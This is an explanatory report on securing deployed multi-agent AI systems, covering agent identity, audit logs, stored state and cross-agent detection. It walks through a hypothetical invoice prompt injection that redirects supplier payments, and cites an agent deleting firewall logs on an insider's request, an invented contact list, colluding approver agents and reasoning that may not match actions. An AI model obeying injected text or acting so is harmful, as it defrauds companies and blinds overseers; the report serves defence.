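# Security controls in deployed multi-agent AI systems: logging, identity, stored state and detection of coordinated attacks

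## What are multi-agent AI systems and the controls in question?

An AI agent is a language model running in a software loop. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a database or a payment service, observes the result and repeats until it marks the task complete. A multi-agent system has two or more agents whose outputs affect one another. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, and some agents can spend money or change records without a person's approval.

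Agents act on text, much of it from strangers. An agent may follow instructions contained in an email or document it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. Security bodies recommend four controls to organisations that deploy agents. The ideas behind these controls predate AI, but agents make all of them harder to apply. Each agent should have its own identity. Logs should cover what the agents do and what they pass to one another. Whatever the system stores between runs should be traceable and reversible. Defenders should be able to search the records of many agents at once, because an attacker can spread the parts of an attack over several of them.

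### Agents and how they are joined

A language model can only produce text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) explains that to use a tool, the model outputs a call with parameters, and the surrounding software carries it out. That software also holds the credentials. This separation matters for security because permission checks and logs in the surrounding software are ordinary code, which a prompt cannot switch off as long as the agent has no write access to it.

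The field has no agreed definition of an agent. Weber counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at Gradient Institute for the Australian government, reserves the word for systems with the loop. The narrower definition suits security better because the loop lets a system take further action in response to what it reads.

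Nor does the number of models settle whether a system is multi-agent. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, require at least two separately addressable participants that can influence each other, and both may run on the same model. They call each participant a principal. In computer security the word covers any person, service or agent with its own identity, to which an organisation can grant permissions and attribute actions. (Reid and colleagues keep it for the humans and organisations behind the agents.)

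Developers connect agents in a few standard ways. An orchestrator is a central agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to worker agents by writing their prompts, and collects the results. In a pipeline, the order is fixed in advance, and each stage's output goes into the next stage's prompt. Peers message one another directly, with no central agent. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes the same production line built two ways, once with an orchestrator and once with peers. In the orchestrator version, an agent for the conveyor coordinated six agents, each in charge of a machine module. In the peer version, the engineers removed the conveyor agent and gave each of the six a tool for messaging a named peer, so an agent that finished its step moved the plate along and notified the next.

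A system's layout determines where evidence of its activity is recorded. *InconLens* (2026) points out that an orchestrator's messages summarise the progress of the whole task, so its records cover much of the run. However, they show what the workers reported, which may differ from what they did. Further layers of management make this worse, and *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) warns that errors can propagate through the chain. Systems of peers have no central record unless somebody builds one.

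Weber reports that centrally controlled designs, with either an orchestrator or a simpler router that sends each request to one specialist, were the most frequent among published case studies from one framework platform. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, found that few had deliberately connected their agents. The main exception was coding assistants that start their own workers. Elsewhere, agents working for different employees interacted only through shared documents, calendars or codebases. The two findings are compatible because Weber's is about the design of existing systems, not how many companies have set out to build one. Reid and colleagues' finding also means that a company can end up with a multi-agent system that nobody designed, in which case probably nobody has planned its logging either.

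### An invoice with a hidden instruction

Suppose a company pays its suppliers with three agents in a pipeline. A reading agent extracts the supplier, the amount and the bank account from each invoice. A planning agent compares the invoice with the purchase orders and works out what is due. A paying agent has access to the bank. An invoice arrives with an instruction, invisible to a human reader, to record a new bank account for a regular supplier. The reading agent follows it and writes the new account into a supplier file that all three agents use. The planning agent finds a genuine order for the invoiced amount and requests payment. The paying agent then sends the money to the wrong account. The company discovers the error three weeks later, when the supplier calls to ask about the missing payment.

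The case is invented, but officials worry about very similar ones. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners, describes a compromised procurement agent whose payments leave audit logs that "appear legitimate".

The agents passed each other several things, including messages such as the planning agent's request. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange fixed fields instead of free prose, citing a study by Cemri and colleagues in which roughly a third of multi-agent failures came from miscoordination between agents. Fixed fields would reveal a missing account number, but not that the one in this case, which is correctly formatted, belongs to a thief.

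The agents also shared state. The supplier file outlives the run, so the next legitimate invoice from the same supplier will be misdirected too. A harmless real case occurred in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Reid and colleagues report that every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for the list while humans told them it didn't exist.

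The reading agent cannot move money, but its output triggered a payment by an agent that can. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a party without a permission gets a party that has it to act. Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents especially prone to this, because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever is prompting them. Yang and colleagues describe the same pattern in an example where outside content passes through trusted agents to one with a privileged tool. Only someone who traces origin and authority across the whole run can see the violation, because the input was allowed, the intermediate task looked reasonable, and the final action was valid for its immediate sender.

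### When is a failure really multi-agent?

The use of three agents may not explain the theft. Yang and colleagues propose testing such explanations by running the attack again without interaction between the agents and comparing the results. They distinguish four roles that interaction can play.

| Role of interaction | What the comparison shows | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure stays largely the same without the interaction | A single agent that both reads and pays invoices follows the hidden instruction just as often |
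| Amplified | The failure is still possible alone, but interaction changes its likelihood, reach, persistence, privilege or impact | The shared supplier file carries the false account to agents that never opened the invoice |
| Created by composition | The failure disappears without the interaction | Two documents hold fragments that are harmless apart, and the planning agent's summary of both amounts to an order to pay |
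| Structurally multi-agent | Removing the relation would remove the property under test, so the experimenter must keep it and vary something else | Two agents that should approve payments independently collude |

The incident alone doesn't show whether the invoice theft is an ordinary prompt-injection problem or one that interaction between the agents made worse. To find out, someone would have to give one agent all the tools of the three, feed it the same invoice many times, and compare how often it and the pipeline misdirect the money. If the single agent fails as often, the company has an ordinary prompt-injection problem that happened to occur in a pipeline. If the pipeline fails more often, or the damage lasts longer, interaction has amplified the problem. The pipeline might also do better than the single agent, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that interaction does not always make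 a system less secure.

Researchers seldom run this comparison. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate multi-agent security. Of these, 21 examined effects that a single agent could also show, but only six of the 21 tested a single agent. Some works studied several effects, so the groups overlap, and 36 examined effects with no single-agent equivalent. Of those 36, 12 varied the relation between agents in a way that isolates its influence. An experiment in which an attack succeeds against a team of agents is therefore usually weak evidence that teamwork caused the vulnerability, though it is good evidence that the team is vulnerable.

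The test sorts failures by cause, but an investigator has to find the evidence. Even if the theft is wholly inherited, that evidence is spread across the records of three agents, a shared file and a bank.

### Four questions for an investigator

Once the supplier has rung, somebody at the company has to find out:

1. What happened?
2. Which agent did it, and on whose authority?
3. What stored information influenced it?
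4. Were other agents affected?

The investigator uses logging to answer the first question, agent identity for the second, control over persistent state for the third and cross-agent search for the fourth. Most of this work happens after the money has gone. Identity can also help prevent a loss when it lets the company give each agent narrow permissions. Reid and colleagues class identity, logging and shared records as foundational controls, meaning infrastructure that other controls depend on. The four controls also depend on one another.

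The logs may include both traces and audit logs. A trace is the linked record of an agent's inputs, intermediate reasoning, tool calls and tool results during one run. Developers make traces mainly for debugging, and may trim or delete them when the bug is fixed. An audit log is a record of who did what and when, which an organisation keeps as evidence and protects from alteration. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes the phrase "documentary evidence of specific events" in its entry for *audit log*. Under its stricter entry for *audit trail*, the record should let someone reconstruct the sequence of activities from inception to result.

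In the invoice case, the audit log may hold one line giving the amount, destination account and time of the payment, while the trace may hold the text of the hidden instruction. She needs the audit log to establish that the payment took place and the trace to understand why. Even a complete trace only lists events, and the reader has to work out which depended on which. In their audit of evaluation works, Yang and colleagues found that one of the 20 that examined full traces recorded such dependencies explicitly.

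Suppose all three agents share the name "finance-service" and its key. A log entry recording that "finance-service" changed the supplier's account would be accurate, but it wouldn't identify which agent made the change. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, observes that a static key does not prove identity, because anyone who holds it can call the service. Authentication means verifying that a caller is who it claims to be, and authorisation means deciding what that caller may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, treats these as separate problems and adds two more: how a person delegates authority to an agent, and how to tie a logged action back to a human's approval.

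The distinction matters in practice here because the theft could pass both checks. A paying agent with its own credential would authenticate correctly, and it has permission to pay suppliers. Nobody has authorised it to pay this particular account, but neither check covers that. Reid and colleagues recommend authorising each privileged action afresh when it happens. That would help in this case only if the check also covered where the account number came from, which is a question about stored data.

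The second half of question two, on whose authority, can go unanswered separately. If the agents run under an employee's own login, the log will attribute the payment to the employee. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that a party cannot later deny an action it took. The employee could truthfully deny making the payment, but nobody could check this from the log. Identity controls need logging just as much, because even a perfect register of agents shows which agents exist but not what they did.

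Suppose the altered supplier file also causes a second payment to the thief, two weeks after the first. The investigator pulls the trace of that run and finds an honest invoice, a correct amount and no hidden instruction. The cause lies in a different run, and only the stored account number connects the two. To find that earlier run, she needs provenance, a record of which agent wrote the entry, when, and from which document. Provenance requires agent identities to name the writer and a log to date the change. If the system kept earlier versions of the file, she can restore one, but restoring the whole file would also erase three weeks of legitimate changes. Deleting the malicious invoice achieves little by itself because, as Yang and colleagues stress, removing the source of an attack leaves its effects wherever the system has already copied them.

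The investigator also has to check the other agents. Perhaps the company has four subsidiaries, each with its own reading agent, and each agent received one invoice that changed one supplier's bank details. Suppliers do change banks, so each change looks normal to the people monitoring that subsidiary. But all four changes use the same new account, so together they look like a coordinated attack, meaning one whose purpose shows only when its parts are viewed together. A monitor can only detect what is in the data it covers, so finding the pattern requires querying all four sets of records at once. The query works if the records exist, the agents in them have distinct and consistent names, and the search covers stored files as well as messages. The investigator can then use the results to find which other supplier files to repair and which payments she may still have time to stop.

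## What controls do security bodies and laws call for?

Almost everything that security bodies ask of companies running agents is voluntary. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which requires logging only in systems it classes as high-risk. That requirement does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Laws on data protection and financial records cover agents as they cover other software, but do not address how agents work together.

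The most detailed advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with five agencies from the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would not let agents pay its suppliers, so the controls below matter most to companies that already use agents for riskier tasks than the agencies recommend.

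The agencies also divide the work, asking developers to build in agent identities and unified logs, and operators to monitor and restrict whatever they deploy. A company that buys its agents can't build in these identities and logs itself and can only check, before buying, whether the supplier has done so.

### Identity and permissions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to be a separate principal with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The agent proves its identity with a private key. The operator lists every agent and its permitted role in a trusted registry, and the system refuses any agent or key missing from it. When two agents connect, or an agent calls a service, each side authenticates the other, whereas an ordinary web connection usually authenticates only the server. The operator periodically compares the registry with the agents actually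 running, because some agents can start others.

The agencies recommend mutual authentication "to ensure non-repudiation", but the protocol they name, mutual TLS, does not ensure it. Mutual TLS lets each side check the other's identity while the connection is open. It leaves no signed copy of a message that an investigator could verify later. Signing authorised commands, which the agencies recommend separately, would provide one.

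The agencies advise developers to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done, to issue credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them, and to have a central service decide on every request. They advise this because an approval can outlast the conditions that justified it. In one of their scenarios, a customer-support system checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker later takes over a scheduling component, the agent keeps using the old approvals to call sensitive account functions. The attacker can then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the company has not separated its agents properly.

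Agents should also be unable to expand their own permissions, or to delegate authority without an expiry time and a record of the chain of grants. An investigator could use that record to find out who authorized an agent's actions. Reid and colleagues add that each running copy of an agent needs its own identity, because copies of the same design would otherwise look the same in the logs. They recommend tying each identity to a named owner. They also recommend that shutting down an orchestrator stop the workers it started, and that every agent have a time limit so that any worker still running eventually stops.

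### Logs that agents cannot change

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend unified audit logs of all interactions between agents. They also recommend that operators record tool calls and their results, changes to identities and privileges, and what agents read from or write to memory.

The agencies also recommend running agents in isolated environments without write access to the logs, and requiring human approval before any log records are deleted. They give the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere on a company's file systems. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Removing its write access to the logs would have prevented this, and a required review would at least have shown the request to a human.

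An agent without write access cannot keep its own log, so the surrounding software has to create it. This helps with logging actions, because the software records the tool call that took place rather than the model's account of it, but it doesn't help with logging intent. In their draft on agent identity, Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log both their actions and their intent in a tamper-proof way. Software can preserve a model's stated reasons, but Reid and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it acts on. A tamper-proof log of intent would therefore prove only that nobody had altered the model's explanation.

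The agencies also acknowledge that long reasoning chains produce very large logs, much of them repetitive and loosely structured. They recommend storage-efficient methods that lose no critical information, but leave operators to decide which information is critical. That is hard to know in advance in a multi-agent system, because messages that look redundant in one run may be needed to explain a failure in a later one.

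Even complete logs may not show which agent caused a harm. Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why investigators fail to trace an outcome to an agent. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to recognise in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Reid and colleagues regard the first two as record-keeping problems. In the third case, investigators can at most attribute the outcome to the participating agents as a group.

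### Rollback and detection

The agencies say less about stored state. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend versioning and rollback so that operators can return a system to "known-good agent behaviours", and they ask operators to classify actions by how reversible they are. They do not specifically recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent's long-term memory or tracing a stored entry to the agent that wrote it. Their closest recommendation is that agents show where key parts of a response came from.

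Reid and colleagues recommend measures closer to what the invoice investigator needs. They suggest recording the provenance of shared files, marking which contents somebody has verified and which an agent merely generated, and adding checkpoints to long tasks. In the invoice case, marking the supplier's new account number this way would have let the paying agent's permission check detect that the number came from an invoice and that nobody had confirmed it. Rolling back to a checkpoint would have helped less, since it couldn't recover money that had already left the bank.

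The agencies want operators to detect attacks in progress by comparing agents' behaviour with rules or a baseline of normal activity, and to trigger an alert or a pause when it deviates. They also want several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against the logs. The agencies admit that detection tuned to normal behaviour can miss an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity. They warn that one compromised agent could set off coordinated misbehaviour across many others, which would be hard to attribute and contain.

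Security bodies and laws don't explicitly call for search across agents as a separate control, although such a search would run on a unified log. Reid and colleagues recommend tools for searching and clustering the traces of many agents, but mainly to help overloaded human reviewers, not to find coordinated attacks. Of the four controls in this report, cross-agent search probably has the least explicit support in official guidance.

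### A theft with honest logs

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement scenario that is useful for testing the whole list of controls. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's privileges. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, and the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

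The agencies partly blame weak identity controls, but stronger ones would not have changed these log entries, because the trusted agent really did approve the payments. Narrower permissions would have limited the loss. A fresh check on each request might have stopped some payments if it covered more than the agent's name and role. Records of tool results would have shown an investigator where the agent's instructions came from.

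The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a human as well when the stakes are high. How much a second agent adds depends on how independent it is of the first. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The study used test questions rather than payment requests, so the figure may not carry over, but it does suggest that companies should be wary of treating two approvals from the same model as independent.

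### OWASP's ten risks and NIST's unfinished work

The agencies refer organisations to OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, for help identifying risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a list of ten risks for agents, which staff from NIST, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, among others, helped to review. Several of these risks correspond to controls discussed here. One is the abuse of identities and privileges, which according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes agents that reuse or leak inherited credentials. Others are memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures. The list has no entry for inadequate logging, although OWASP's long-running list for web applications does.

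Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks are not theoretical, and their announcement names a real incident for six of the ten. The four without one include insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, the two risks that most clearly require more than one agent. The announcement's evidence is therefore mostly about single agents and their tools, although incidents of these two kinds may have happened by December 2025.

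OWASP also proposes countermeasures, which *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) summarises as checks on an agent's intent and on the content of its memory, minimal permissions for each tool, cryptographic authentication between agents, and monitoring of behaviour. The countermeasures overlap heavily with the Five Eyes list, and neither is binding.

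In the United States, NIST has two relevant projects, but neither has yet produced a finished document on multi-agent systems. One concerns agent identity and began with the draft by Booth and colleagues. Besides identity and delegation, they propose tracking where an agent's prompts and input data came from so that access decisions can take the source into account, which the permission checks in the invoice case could not do. Booth and colleagues limit the project to agents inside an enterprise and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work.

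The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk by one of its co-authors. The planned result is a practice guide with example systems that NIST will build from commercial products. For now, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page of the NIST centre running the project, still lists it as soliciting comments. The centre has published a summary of the responses and takes further feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use instead of "AI".)

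NIST's other project builds on SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with supplementary guidance, tailored from a general baseline. NIST proposes five overlays, including one for multi-agent systems. That overlay could, for instance, specify what the catalogue's existing controls on audit records mean when the parties are agents. As of October 2026, the only draft on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was an annotated outline for predictive AI. Federal agencies already have to use the SP 800-53 catalogue, so a finished overlay could strongly influence how they secure AI systems. Private companies could ignore it unless a customer or regulator required it.

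Private certification can also make a recommended control mandatory for those who seek it. Reid and colleagues note that AIUC-1, a standard for companies that want their agents certified, requires them to log the full chain of execution.

### What the EU will require

The AI Act's logging duties are legally binding but general. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify when the system may present a risk, follow its performance after sale, and monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, who develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer to keep logs under their control for at least six months.

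These duties were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but shortly before then the EU adopted an amending regulation that postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas' post *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which the National Law Review says include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the amendments as mainly changing deadlines and supervisors' powers while keeping the Act's risk-based approach.

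A set of agents that screens job applicants would fall within these duties, while one that pays suppliers' invoices normally would not, even if the sums were large. Even for a high-risk system, Article 12 does not mention messages between agents, separate identities for them or protection of the logs against alteration. A provider might conclude that it has to log messages between agents because they are relevant to identifying risks, but that would be its own interpretation. A deployer has to keep only the logs under its control, which may be few if it runs its agents on somebody else's platform.

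### Which controls a deployer can apply

Most of this advice assumes that one organisation can configure the whole system. Reid and colleagues, in their August 2026 report for the Australian government, divide deployments into three tiers according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

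How far a company can trust agents depends on the tier. It can trust its own agents because it knows where they come from. In a federation, it relies on the common rules and on whoever administers them. In the open, it should distrust agents by default, and contain and verify every interaction. Participants there may still voluntarily adopt common standards and build public infrastructure to support them, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance. The tiers limit the controls in the Five Eyes guidance roughly as follows.

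| Control | One governing organisation | Several under agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and registry | The deployer issues every identity and can block any unregistered agent | The deployer identifies its own agents; a common registry needs agreement | The deployer can check what a stranger's agent presents, if a usable public identity system exists |
| Logs of exchanges | The deployer can record both sides | The deployer records its own side; the rest depends on shared logging | The deployer has its own side only |
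| Rollback and shutdown | The deployer can reach every agent and store | The deployer can reach its own; repairs elsewhere need a partner's help | The deployer can reach its own and break off contact |
| Cross-agent search | The deployer can search all records | The deployer can search its own records and whatever partners share | The deployer can search its own records and public information |

Some controls have different effects in different tiers, as well as becoming harder to apply. Refusing every agent missing from the registry is sensible inside one company, but in an open environment it would shut out every new customer's agent and defeat the purpose of operating there. Booth and colleagues' work covers only enterprise agents, so it will mostly help the first tier.

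A company may be in a higher tier than it thinks. Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier through its own decisions about where to deploy, but they also warn that customers' agents may start using a service built for human customers. The system then includes an agent that the company doesn't govern, so somebody else's decision has changed the company's tier, perhaps without its noticing. A company may also think it is in a higher tier than it is. An agent that a vendor runs on the company's behalf still counts as singular governance, because Reid and colleagues treat the company and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent. The company then has authority over the agent, but may have to exercise it through a contract.

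### How much do the frameworks cover?

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security and governance frameworks against 193 threats to measure how well the frameworks address multi-agent systems. A framework got 1 for minimal guidance on a threat, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. OWASP's agent list scored highest, at 65.3%.

That figure is the share of threats for which OWASP scored 2 or 3. It is not a share of the maximum score, as the paper's other numbers confirm. OWASP covers 126 of the 193 threats, 28 with a score of 3 and the other 98 with a score of 2, which leaves 67 at 1. The average score is therefore

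(28 × 3 + 98 × 2 + 67 × 1) / 193 = 1.798,

exactly the average that Nguyen and colleagues report. As a share of the maximum it would be 59.9%, a flattering way to count, since a framework with nothing useful to offer would still get 33%. A more telling number is the 28 threats with a score of 3. The best framework in the comparison has specific mitigations for about one threat in seven.

Two others each reached 62.2%: a toolkit from the US Defense Department's chief digital and AI office, and ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model for agents from two authors at Amazon Web Services. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covered 52.8%, and NIST's general framework for managing AI risk covered 48.7%. The lowest score was 6.2%. Every framework scored 1 on the same five threats.

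Some of the categories match the controls this report covers. OWASP did best on identity and provenance, averaging 2.16, and on memory poisoning, at 2.12. The highest average on timing and monitoring was 1.83, for a 2023 framework from the EU's cybersecurity agency. That framework predates most current agent systems and covers monitoring as part of general IT security. Across all 16 frameworks, the weakest category was non-determinism, a model's tendency to act differently when given the same input.

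These results do not fit the statement in Nguyen and colleagues' abstract that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. If a framework scores 2 or 3 on a share *f* of a category's threats and 1 on the rest, its average can't exceed 1 + 2*f*. OWASP averages 2.16 on identity, so it covers at least 58% of the threats in that category, counting a score of 2 or 3 as coverage. The statement would be fair as a description of the 16 frameworks' average, which stays below 1.6 in every category.

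The method makes the figures less certain than their decimals suggest. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to propose about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of agent systems, and a professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them. Nguyen and colleagues then organised the threats into the 193 main items. They acknowledge that the threats are plausible but not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities. Some entries hardly concern security, such as one about regional teams of annotators who teach a company's agents different values. The method and results sections report no check on whether independent scorers would agree, and the headline figure depends on where the line between a 1 and a 2 is drawn.

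The choice of threats also biases the result. Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to propose only threats that differ from those facing single AI models. The scores therefore leave out the ordinary security problems that general frameworks handle well, which explains some of the low scores. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, and a list written for agents unsurprisingly ranked first. The comparison predates the Five Eyes guidance of May 2026, but it includes two earlier documents by many of the same agencies. Nguyen and colleagues criticise these for having no guidance on trust between agents.

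### Is existing security practice enough?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that organisations should handle agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, because AI systems run on ordinary software and hardware and face many of the same threats. They say principles such as least privilege and continuous monitoring therefore still apply. NIST similarly says in a post on agent identity that many of the difficulties with agents are ones identity systems have had for decades.

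Nguyen and colleagues argue that most existing frameworks rest on four assumptions that do not hold for multi-agent systems: that a program follows a predictable path, that it stays within known trust boundaries, that it keeps no state between runs, and that defenders can recognise malicious inputs.

Some of these assumptions deserve criticism more than others. Databases have kept state for decades, and engineers know how to version and restore it. Security architects have also been moving away for years from the idea that anything inside a system can be trusted. "Zero trust", which the Five Eyes agencies recommend for agents, means checking every request wherever it comes from. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) similarly drops the division of threats to agents into internal and external, and records which boundaries each threat crosses.

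The argument about recognising malicious inputs is much stronger. A conventional filter looks for code or data that doesn't belong, but the hidden instruction in the invoice was ordinary language in a document the agent was supposed to read. Unpredictable behaviour is also a real difficulty, because an agent that passes a test once may behave differently later. A permission check in ordinary code still works when the model behaves erratically, but a baseline of normal behaviour becomes harder to define.

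The agencies concede much of this. They write that governance designed for humans doesn't always carry over to agents, that standards are immature, and that analysing components one at a time misses risks that arise between them. They claim that a company's current rules are the right place to start and to add new rules, not that applying the current ones to agents will make the company safe. Nguyen and colleagues mostly argue against a stronger claim than the agencies make.

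Reid and colleagues distinguish between management practices that companies can extend to agents and those that depend on facts about people. Companies can limit each agent's permissions, separate duties and keep audit trails, as they have long done to manage unreliable people. Other practices are less suited to agents. Employees make different mistakes from one another, but many copies of one agent can repeat the same flaw at once. The threat of dismissal doesn't deter an agent. Agents can also act faster than people can review their actions, which undermines the human approvals that the Five Eyes agencies recommend for high-impact actions. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and adding known errors to the approval queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

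Neither the agencies nor Nguyen and colleagues report attacking the same multi-agent system with and without the recommended controls, which would be the best test of whether the controls work. Nguyen and colleagues' scores compare what documents contain, so they can't show whether a company that followed every item on OWASP's list would suffer fewer thefts than one that only managed its passwords and permissions well.

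## What do agent frameworks log?

Agent frameworks and monitoring tools usually record the steps of a run. Some also keep text such as prompts, tool arguments and tool results, depending on their settings, but the main open standard advises leaving it out by default. An investigator may therefore learn that an agent edited a supplier file but not what it wrote there. Logs built to reveal tampering are rare. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, found them in about 5% of 70 agent projects.

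### How a trace is built

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, builds each trace from spans. A span represents one unit of work, such as a call to a model. It has a name, start and end times, and attributes that describe the work. All spans in a trace share a trace ID. Each also has its own span ID and the ID of its parent, the operation that started it. The root span, which covers the whole operation, has no parent ID. Software can rebuild the run as a tree by collecting all spans with the same trace ID and attaching each to its parent.

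In OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a 2026 guide, the root span of an agent's trace covers the whole agent run, with a child span for each model call and each tool call. A trace of the invoice theft might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Work |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | Process the invoice |
| B | A | Run the reading agent |
| C | B | Call the model |
| D | B | Call the tool that updates the supplier file |
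| E | A | Run the planning agent |
| F | A | Run the paying agent |
| G | F | Call the payment tool |

The parent IDs show which operation started which, but not where the data came from. They link the payment (G) to the paying agent (F) and then to the whole run (A). They do not link it to the file update (D), although the money went to the thief because of the account number D wrote. The second payment would have its own trace ID.

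Even this tree may be incomplete. If the three agents run as separate services, each has to pass the trace and span IDs along with its request. According to Dash0, a monitoring vendor, if a service doesn't receive these IDs, its spans form a separate trace and leave a gap in the original one. Dash0 says a span can also go missing because the program crashes before sending it, the network fails, or the company keeps only a sample.

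Sampling is common because traces are bulky. In head-based sampling, the software decides whether to keep a trace when the root span starts, before anybody can know that the invoice is dishonest. Suppose a company keeps one trace in ten at random, and each of its four subsidiaries receives one invoice with the same false account. To notice the match, an investigator needs at least two of the four traces. The chance of having them is

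1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. Tail-based sampling waits until more spans have arrived, so it can keep traces that contain an error. That would not help much here, because all four runs finished without one. A sample is good enough for measuring how fast a system runs, but it makes poor evidence.

### What OpenTelemetry's conventions record

Tools from different vendors can only produce comparable traces if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines field names for model and tool calls. The record of each model call must include the operation type and the provider, and should include the requested model and a conversation ID when available. The conventions also recommend recording token counts, the reason the model stopped, and the name of the model that answered. The messages sent to the model, its replies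 and its system instructions are recorded only if a developer opts in.

A span for a tool call should likewise include the tool's name and, if available, an ID for the call, but the arguments and the result are opt-in. In the invoice case, span D would by default show that the reading agent called a tool named something like "update supplier", but not which supplier or which account. The conventions define no field for the permission the agent used or the person who approved the call, although developers can add their own.

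OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds an ID, name and version for each agent. The application supplies these labels, which help tell agents apart but are not verified identities. OpenTelemetry also notes that many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the monitoring software may record the wrong model provider.

How much a trace records also depends on where the agent runs. OpenTelemetry distinguishes agents that run inside the developer's own program, such as those built with LangChain or CrewAI, from remote services such as AWS Bedrock Agents. A developer can record every step of an agent that runs inside the program. With a remote agent, the caller sees the request and the response, but sees the steps in between only if the service reports them. Automatic monitoring can also miss tool calls, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to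 add spans for these by hand. Calls to tools that a company wrote itself, such as a payment tool, are likely to be among those missed.

OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions as in development, so they can change. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the provider field and reorganised chat history, and 1.38 added details of tool calls. The next three versions added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting agents to tools), document retrieval and workflows. The conventions are now in a separate repository, according to *Moved*, a notice on OpenTelemetry's website. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August.

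Unfinished conventions make logs harder for investigators to search. OpenTelemetry asks tools built for version 1.36 or earlier to keep using the old fields unless a developer opts in to the new ones. One company's agents may therefore store the same information under different names, and a search for the new name would miss records stored under the old one.

### Defaults differ between tools

The rule against recording text by default exists for three reasons: storage costs, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data than to users' data. Not every tool follows the rule. What gets logged often depends more on the recording software than on the agent, as the options for a single framework show.

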